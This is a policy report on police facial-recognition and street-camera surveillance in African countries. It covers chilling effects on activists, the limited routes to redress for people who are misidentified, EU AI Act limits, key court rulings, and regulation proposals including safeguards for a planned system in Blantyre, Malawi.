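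*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed research in these countries. It is based on interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition members, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists. All 44 had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The researchers asked how these experiences had changed their behaviour and looked for recurring themes in their answers.

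Interviewees overwhelmingly reported that they censored themselves, that people avoided anyone who might be under surveillance, and that activists had lost trust in one another. A Ugandan who used to speak bluntly on television said that media owners had asked for a milder tone and "now I have to talk in parables". A Zimbabwean activist described giving up large demonstrations for small ones among trusted friends. The loss of trust may do the most political damage, because a movement limited to trusted friends cannot easily grow.

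Murray and colleagues did not count how many people reported each effect. They interviewed people who already believed they were targets, so the study cannot show how common these effects are among ordinary citizens. They also did not think they could separate one surveillance technique from the others, and much of the mistrust came from suspected informers. Wakabi co-wrote the study, so it is not independent of the IDS report.

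*‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023) examines Zimbabwe separately, but the larger study quotes one of its own interviewees saying the words in that title. The two articles therefore seem to share at least some interviews and should not count as two independent confirmations.

Researchers elsewhere have measured behaviour directly. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Views fell by more than a quarter within about two months. This method does not rely on people's accounts of their own fear, but reading an article is very different from joining a march. Murray and colleagues cite a British study of protests against fracking, which is closer to the case of street cameras. One interviewee said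 that police filming had left some local people "too scared to get involved".

There is no widely known measurement of this kind for street cameras in the 11 countries. Wakabi told CIVICUS that activists and journalists are less willing to attend protests because they fear later arrest. allAfrica's *Implications of Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy On Freedom of Expression* (2026) reports that the media freedom organisation MISA expects continuous monitoring under the strategy to change people's behaviour, especially if software flags their messages as risky. The interviews make both claims plausible but do not show how much fear the cameras add to that caused by informers, phone tapping and violence. Police cameras had been in Nairobi for years when huge crowds protested there in 2024, so any deterrent effect was far from complete, though some people may have stayed at home.

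Researchers could get better evidence by asking residents of two similar districts whether they would attend a lawful protest, then repeating the question after police had installed cameras in one of them. Without such figures, governments have an advantage in court, as Murray and colleagues argue. Nobody can show a judge the speeches that people were too frightened to give, whereas a security agency can describe a successful operation.

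### What a wrongly identified person can do

Facial recognition software could mistake a bystander for someone who threw stones at a protest, and police could arrest the bystander at home two days later.

#### Finding out about the match

A bystander cannot challenge a facial recognition match without knowing about it. Constitutions commonly require police to give the reason for an arrest, but an officer can satisfy this by naming the suspected offence. None of the 11 countries is known to require police to disclose that facial recognition led them to a suspect. In Kenya and Nigeria, police who are exempt from data protection rules do not even have to notify the people whose data they collect.

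A defendant may learn of the match at trial, because the defence can normally see the evidence the prosecutor relies on. But if the prosecutor relies on a witness instead, the match may never come up. Someone released without charge is even less likely to learn of it.

#### Getting the footage

The recording could clear the bystander by showing the stone-thrower's height or clothes, but access to it depends on each country's exemptions. Nigerians have a good argument for access, Kenyan police can refuse if they are exempt, and Egypt's Interior Ministry can always refuse. In Algeria and Senegal, the data protection authority can check the records on a person's behalf, but a bare confirmation that it has done so would be little use to a defence lawyer.

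Recordings can also be erased. Albert Ojwang, a Kenyan teacher and blogger, died in police custody in Nairobi in June 2025. *Police CCTV should have back-up and independent monitoring* (Kariuki, 2026) reports that a technician testified at the trial over his death that the station's commander had ordered two days of footage erased. The court had not ruled on this allegation by late July 2026. Kenyan law already forbids officers to tamper with evidence and requires station commanders to preserve it. Kariuki argues that such a duty may come too late if one person can destroy the only recording within minutes. The cameras in this case were inside a police station, but street footage could be erased just as easily if the police hold the only copy.

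#### Complaining to the regulator

A data protection authority can often inspect records that a bystander cannot see, and a complaint usually costs less than a lawsuit. In Kenya, the police could reply that their work was exempt, and the Commissioner would have to decide whether it was before considering the rest of the complaint.

Egyptians cannot complain to a regulator about being filmed by the police, and Mozambique had no regulator as of 2025. In Mauritius, a certificate from the Prime Minister could block a complaint. In other countries, the regulator may depend on the government it would have to criticise.

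#### Going to court

Judges can apply constitutional rights even when a data protection law exempts the police. Their main difficulty is getting evidence, because the police may treat the watchlist, the match and the software's settings as security secrets.

A court can reduce this problem by first asking whether the police had legal authority for the system. Mozambique's Constitutional Council reasoned similarly in July 2026. It ruled that a government must have lawful authority to order an internet shutdown before it can try to justify one, according to CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026). A lawyer could make the same argument against facial recognition that no statute permits, although the case did not concern cameras. The government would have to identify a law before asking the judge to defer to its view of the threat.

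Going to court can be dangerous. Nick Opiyo, a Ugandan lawyer who was collecting evidence about the 2020 protest deaths, spent that Christmas in detention on charges that the government dropped nine months later, Bloomberg reports. In June 2026 soldiers seized another lawyer, Erias Lukwago, on the day he was preparing to serve a summons on the head of the army, according to Human Rights Watch. Uganda's Human Rights (Enforcement) Act 2019 offers a strong remedy in law by providing a basis for holding public officers liable for abuses, but claimants need a lawyer who can safely serve the papers.

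#### Obtaining compensation

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles victims of unlawful arrest to compensation, and the constitutions of Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia contain similar guarantees. An exemption in a data protection law cannot remove these rights. But the arrest of an innocent person can be lawful, because police may generally arrest on reasonable suspicion, and they would argue that the match provided it.

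The strength of that argument should depend on how often the software is wrong and whether an officer checked the match. If most alerts are false, as can happen when cameras scan large crowds, an alert alone is a poor reason to arrest anyone. To argue this, the bystander would need the similarity score, the threshold and the system's error record, which the police or the supplier may refuse to disclose.

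People can also bring claims under data protection law. Kenya's Act allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and Nigeria's lets people sue over harm caused by a breach of the Act. But a claim against the police would fail if the exemption had removed the duty they allegedly breached.

#### Going beyond the national courts

People in all 11 countries can complain to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Those in Algeria, Mauritius, Senegal, Uganda and Zambia can also go to the UN Human Rights Committee, because their governments have accepted its complaints procedure. Both bodies normally require complainants to try the national courts first, and neither can force a government to pay. The Committee decided the Mauritian identity card case six years after the Supreme Court ruled on it.

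Nigerians and Senegalese have a faster option in the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS, which accepts human rights cases without requiring a national judgment first. Its rulings are binding, but governments do not always comply.

### Whether all 11 countries lack adequate redress

The IDS researchers, as quoted by ADF, concluded that all 11 countries "currently fail to provide adequate mechanisms for citizens to obtain remedy or redress" for errors or abuse. The known record supports this, as no one in these countries is widely known to have won compensation, or even a correction, after police cameras wrongly identified them. Part of the reason may be that police have made few arrests through automatic matches, but outsiders cannot check because those arrested do not learn how the police found them.

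Some remedies exist in Kenya and Nigeria. Kenyan judges have stopped a state biometric project, and Nigeria's constitution promises compensation for unlawful arrest. Biometric Update summarised the problem as a lack of "strong redress mechanisms", which describes these two countries more accurately than a complete lack of remedies would. Egypt comes closest to having no remedy for the misuse of police footage.

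## Proposals for regulation and the objections to them

The IDS researchers want each government to pass a law specifically on the surveillance of public places. Several of the duties they propose already exist in at least one of the 11 countries, but usually with an exemption that the police can use. A new law would therefore need to state that it applies despite the security exemptions in older statutes. Otherwise Kenyan police, for example, could argue that those exemptions also free them from the new duties.

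### What the researchers recommend

Biometric Update lists most of the report's recommendations. In the interview with CIVICUS, Wakabi also called for independent human rights impact assessments before any new system is introduced, and for parliamentary scrutiny.

| Recommendation | Failure it would address | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A law defining permitted uses | Police rely on a general duty to prevent crime | A use as broad as "public order" would permit almost anything |
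| Limits on storage | Months of sightings reveal a person's habits and contacts | The limits might bind suppliers but not the police |
| A judge's authorisation for some monitoring | Officers can search for anyone they like | The judge hears only the police |
| Independent oversight | Regulators sit inside ministries or depend on the president | A new body may lack money and staff |
| Impact assessments before purchase | No government studied the risks first | Officials may ignore the findings |
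| Open procurement | Auditors and parliaments learn the terms too late | A published price does not reveal who can see the recordings |
| Accessible redress | People cannot correct or challenge a false match | They may never learn that there was a match |
| Contracts that keep data in the country | Suppliers may copy recordings or send them abroad | Engineers can still view them remotely |

The recommendation on storage, as Biometric Update summarises it, is to limit how long technology providers keep data. But the police usually hold the largest archive, so a limit on suppliers alone would leave most of the problem in place.

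The recommendations also depend on each other. A complaints procedure will help few people unless the law also makes police disclose matches, and a regulator cannot check whether police kept to the permitted uses unless the system logs every search. In the press release that IPS ran, Wakabi asked governments to publish their impact assessments. Neither Kenya nor Zambia requires publication.

Wakabi also wants exporting countries and donors to control the sale and financing of these systems more strictly. For most of the projects in the IDS report, that would mean persuading the Chinese state to restrict its own companies and banks. African parliaments can act without waiting for this by attaching conditions to the loans they approve.

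### The EU's limits on live facial recognition

The best-known model for a list of permitted uses is the European Union's AI Act. It prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets out:

- finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
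- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even for these purposes, a country must first pass its own law allowing the practice. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each use needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, who must limit the time, area and people covered to what is strictly necessary. The police must also notify the data protection authority of each use, and nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of a match.

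Under these rules, police in Nairobi could not scan a street for pickpockets, although catching pickpockets was one of the first reasons the government gave for its six-city project. They might get approval to spend a few days looking for a known al-Shabaab suspect near a threatened building.

The limits on live use have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Searches of recorded footage fall under separate rules for high-risk AI, which will normally require approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours. Those rules were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An African legislature that copied only the live rules would leave out the search police are most likely to make,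 comparing a recording with a database after a crime.

#### The exclusion for national security

The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whichever body uses them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a camera system used to find both terrorists and burglars. The exemption is therefore narrower than Egypt's, which excludes everything the Interior Ministry holds.

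The police could still try to avoid the limits by describing an operation as national security. The digital rights organisation CDT (2024) gives the example of a search for a terrorism suspect at a large gathering, which could count as either law enforcement or national security. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, notes that the two are hard to separate institutionally as well as by definition. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025) calls the result a dangerous grey area. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* uses internal documents to show how France and other member states lobbied for security exemptions.

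Hungary's case shows that the prohibition also needs enforcement. In 2025 Hungary made taking part in Pride events an offence and used facial recognition against protesters, possibly in direct breach of the Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. The European Commission can take a member state to court for breaking EU law. The African Union has no body with comparable power over a national police force, so a similar African law would depend on national judges and regulators.

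The Act does little for Africans directly because it regulates the EU market. It does not stop a European company from selling African police a system whose use the Act would restrict in the EU.

### What court rulings have changed

A British court imposed rules on live facial recognition even though no law dealt specifically with the technology. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after they used it near him in Cardiff, on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found three faults. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The impact assessment wrongly assumed that the system did not interfere with privacy rights. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

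However, the court accepted that police could use the technology under their general powers if their published policies were clear enough, and it found the two deployments proportionate. The system deleted unmatched faces almost immediately, and the court considered the effect on each passer-by negligible. It refused to multiply that effect by the number of people scanned. The UN human rights office's haystack argument supports the opposite conclusion because it counts the effect on everyone. A judge in Nairobi or Lusaka could follow either approach, and the choice could decide a case about live cameras.

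The ruling improved police practice but did not reduce the amount of scanning. South Wales Police rewrote their policies and resumed live scanning, and London's police now use it on a large scale. The government did not begin consulting on a dedicated legal framework until December 2025.

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is more useful to protesters. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the protest online and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of the demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights held that using facial recognition to identify and find a peaceful protester violated the rights to privacy and free expression. It said live facial recognition required the highest level of justification.

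Glukhin could not prove that the police had used the software, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The judges accepted that they had used it, partly because it was hard to explain otherwise how officers had identified him so quickly, and partly because the government did not expressly deny it. Ugandan or Kenyan protesters who suspect that police identified them through a camera match face the same difficulty. If African courts reasoned the same way, the police would no longer benefit from keeping no records. The decision gave Glukhin little practical protection, however, because Russia had already left the Council of Europe and stopped complying with new judgments.

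South Africa's Constitutional Court has considered what a judge's authorisation must involve. In *amaBhungane v Minister of Justice* (2021), an investigative journalism centre challenged the interception law after the state had recorded phone calls of its managing partner, Sam Sole. The law already required a judge's approval. The court found this inadequate because:

- the rules for appointing the judge did not secure enough independence
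- the judge heard only the state's side
- people under surveillance never learned of it, even afterwards
- the law lacked proper rules for storing, sharing and destroying the data
- it gave lawyers and journalists too little protection

The court gave parliament three years to correct the law. Until then, the state had to notify people within 90 days after an interception of their communications ended, unless a judge allowed a delay. The ruling does not cover street cameras, but each fault the court found could recur if judges approved searches of a face archive. A law that only added a requirement for a judge's approval would satisfy the wording of the IDS recommendation but not the South African standard.

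### Whether new laws would legitimise the cameras

Jili warns that new surveillance laws may criminalise ordinary people. According to iAfrica, Jili also cautioned that a government could present its cameras as legitimate simply by claiming to have regulated them. Jili thinks the harder question is how societies balance security, accountability and civil liberties once institutions depend on the technology.

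Recent legislation gives this view some support. CIPESA observes that in the past few years many African countries have passed laws that permit surveillance, require biometric data collection or limit encryption. In South Africa's amaBhungane case, the court also declared the state's bulk interception of communications unlawful because no statute authorised it. Parliament responded with an intelligence law, signed in March 2025, that authorises bulk interception subject to a judge's approval.

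But police in all 11 countries have installed cameras without a law, and people who want to challenge them have no clear rule to cite. Jili (2022), in *Africa*, also wrote that governments "must legislate locally" to prevent abuses of civil rights. The two positions are compatible if the danger lies in what a law contains.

A law that restricts police would prohibit facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes. A law that mainly legitimises surveillance would create a command centre, give a minister power to make rules and leave the safeguards for later. The camera bill that Zambia's president returned in February 2026 was closer to the second kind. An expiry date would also help, because to renew the law, the government would have to show parliament evidence that the cameras had worked.

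Campaigners should be prepared to oppose a weak bill even when no other camera law exists, because a vague statute can make the cameras harder to challenge, as the Zambian bill might have done.

### The case for ending mass surveillance

Some critics want to end mass surveillance instead of regulating it. A 2023 study published by the Institute of Development Studies called for the abolition of surveillance technologies that violate rights and an end to government funding of mass surveillance. Roberts, who edited it, said governments were exceeding their legal powers "with impunity, even when caught red handed". If that is right, further rules may achieve little, since the police already break the existing ones. Roberts also argued that the money would be better spent on public services.

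A government that ignores limits on live facial recognition might also ignore a ban, but compliance with a ban is easier to check. An inspector enforcing a ban needs to establish only whether the software is installed and running, whereas enforcing a list of permitted uses requires examining the reasons for individual searches. This is an advantage in countries where the regulator has few staff and little technical expertise.

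The argument for abolition is less convincing for ordinary cameras, which can deter some crime. A recording can also help a victim or clear a suspect without identifying everyone else in the picture. Removing the cameras would save less than the headline totals suggest, because Nigeria must repay its loan whether or not they work, and Mauritius has signed 20-year leases.

Roberts's position in 2026 leaves room for a compromise, since he accepts digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals. A government could ban live scanning of crowds and automatic searches of the identity register, but still let detectives compare a picture of one suspect with a criminal database. Most existing systems would need only changes to software and access rights, and the cameras could stay. Abolitionists could fairly object that a later government could quickly reverse these changes. Removing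 the software licence and the link to the register from the supplier's contract would make that harder.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Police have good reasons to keep some information secret. A kidnapper who knows which junctions have cameras can drive around them, and a suspect who learns they are on the watchlist may flee. Governments can also argue that a search for an abducted child cannot wait until a court opens on Monday, and that overloaded judges would delay thousands of routine searches.

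In urgent cases, the European rules let police start a search without approval if they request approval within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Nigeria's interception rules allow 48 hours in some emergencies, so the idea is already familiar to at least one of the 11 governments. Officers could routinely avoid prior approval by calling every search urgent. Publishing the number of urgent searches, and how many the judges later rejected, would help parliament notice this.

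Secrecy can also be limited by subject and time. The EU requires police to notify regulators of each use but lets them leave out sensitive operational data. It also publishes annual figures rather than case details. A government could withhold the names on a watchlist while publishing the rules for adding them, the number of people listed and the error rate. The South African approach of telling the target after an investigation ends would do little to hinder the police.

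Speed is a poor argument for skipping an impact assessment before purchase, because governments take years to buy these systems (about four in Mauritius). The objection that judges are overloaded is more serious, and it is a reason to require their prior approval only for the most intrusive searches, such as live scanning or tracking one person's movements over weeks. A senior officer outside the investigation could approve a single comparison after a robbery, and the regulator could check a sample of these approvals later.

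### African AI bills, strategies and charters

Governments have been writing AI policies that could have set rules for surveillance, but most lack legal force. The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, and its first phase began in 2025. The strategy is mainly a plan for development. It encourages member states to manage the risks of AI and adopt their own laws and policies, but police forces are not legally required to follow it.

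Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy for 2026–2030 covers surveillance but does not restrain it. According to MISA's analysis, which allAfrica carried in June 2026, the strategy includes plans for centralised data platforms and AI surveillance infrastructure. It also proposes a "National Reality Check Platform" to verify claims in the media and government communications, but does not name the institution that would run it. The strategy promises transparency and ethical AI, but these promises are not binding unless parliament puts them into law. MISA fears that the government will build the infrastructure first and that the safeguards will remain aspirations.

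In November 2026 Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a National AI Charter, a set of ethical principles to guide the strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). The principles may influence how officials write tenders or train staff, but they give a person misidentified by a camera no rights to enforce and cannot override the national security exceptions in Zimbabwe's data protection law.

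Kenya's AI bill has more potential because a statute can bind the police. Its effect on the six-city project would depend on its exemptions. If it exempted "national security organs" as the data protection regulations define them, it would not cover the police, the main intended users of the cameras. A clause applying the law to the National Police Service and requiring a judge's approval for live facial recognition would protect people on the street more than a long list of high-risk technologies would. Kenya's National AI Strategy, launched in March 2025, cannot bind the police because it is also only a policy.

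Many such documents use UNESCO-style language about human-centred AI, and it has some value. But a general AI law may be the wrong place for detailed camera rules, because it also has to cover hospitals, banks and schools, and rules on watchlists or storage could easily be overlooked. The dedicated camera law that the IDS researchers propose would also cover ordinary video and number plate records that involve little or no AI.

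### Blantyre: a chance to act before the purchase

Malawi, which is not one of the 11 countries, could still set safeguards before it installs AI surveillance cameras. In September 2026 its communications regulator, MACRA, recommended installing AI-powered cameras across Blantyre, the commercial capital, after talks with the city assembly (Whitehead, 2026, *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network for Blantyre*). By early December no contract had been widely reported. Of the five countries in the 2023 IDS study, Malawi was the only one to have rejected a Chinese safe city package.

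Malawi's Data Protection Act of 2024 made MACRA the data protection authority, so the body that recommended the cameras would also have to judge whether they respect people's rights. MACRA's buying record is another reason for outside scrutiny. It awarded a $1.5 million contract for a social media monitoring system only 15 days before technicians began installing it in January 2025, according to allAfrica's *Questions Grow Over Malawi's Social Media Monitoring System Amid Oversight Concerns* (2026). That would hardly be enough time to write an impact assessment, let alone consult the public on it.

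The government and the city could take several steps while the project is still a recommendation:

1. The city states which crimes or traffic problems it wants to reduce, and compares cameras with street lighting and extra patrols.
2. An assessor independent of MACRA studies the risks and publishes the findings.
3. Parliament decides whether to allow facial recognition at all, for which purposes and with whose approval.
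4. The tender asks for the least intrusive equipment that meets the stated need, with facial recognition left out unless parliament has allowed it.
5. The contract includes search logs, storage limits, and access for the auditor and parliament.
6. The city installs a small trial first, with an end date and a published evaluation.

The third step would take the longest, but some of the others could start through rules already in preparation. *MACRA targets stronger data protection compliance* (Chiputula, 2026) reported in July 2026 on proposed regulations for organisations that handle personal data. The drafters could require an assessment for every camera system in a public place, as Nigeria's 2025 directive does, and have someone other than MACRA review the assessment when MACRA has promoted the project.

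Blantyre can reject facial recognition at no cost before it signs with the supplier, but afterwards it might have to pay to have the system changed. The police could also start collecting crime figures now for a later comparison, since they can't collect this baseline once the cameras are running.
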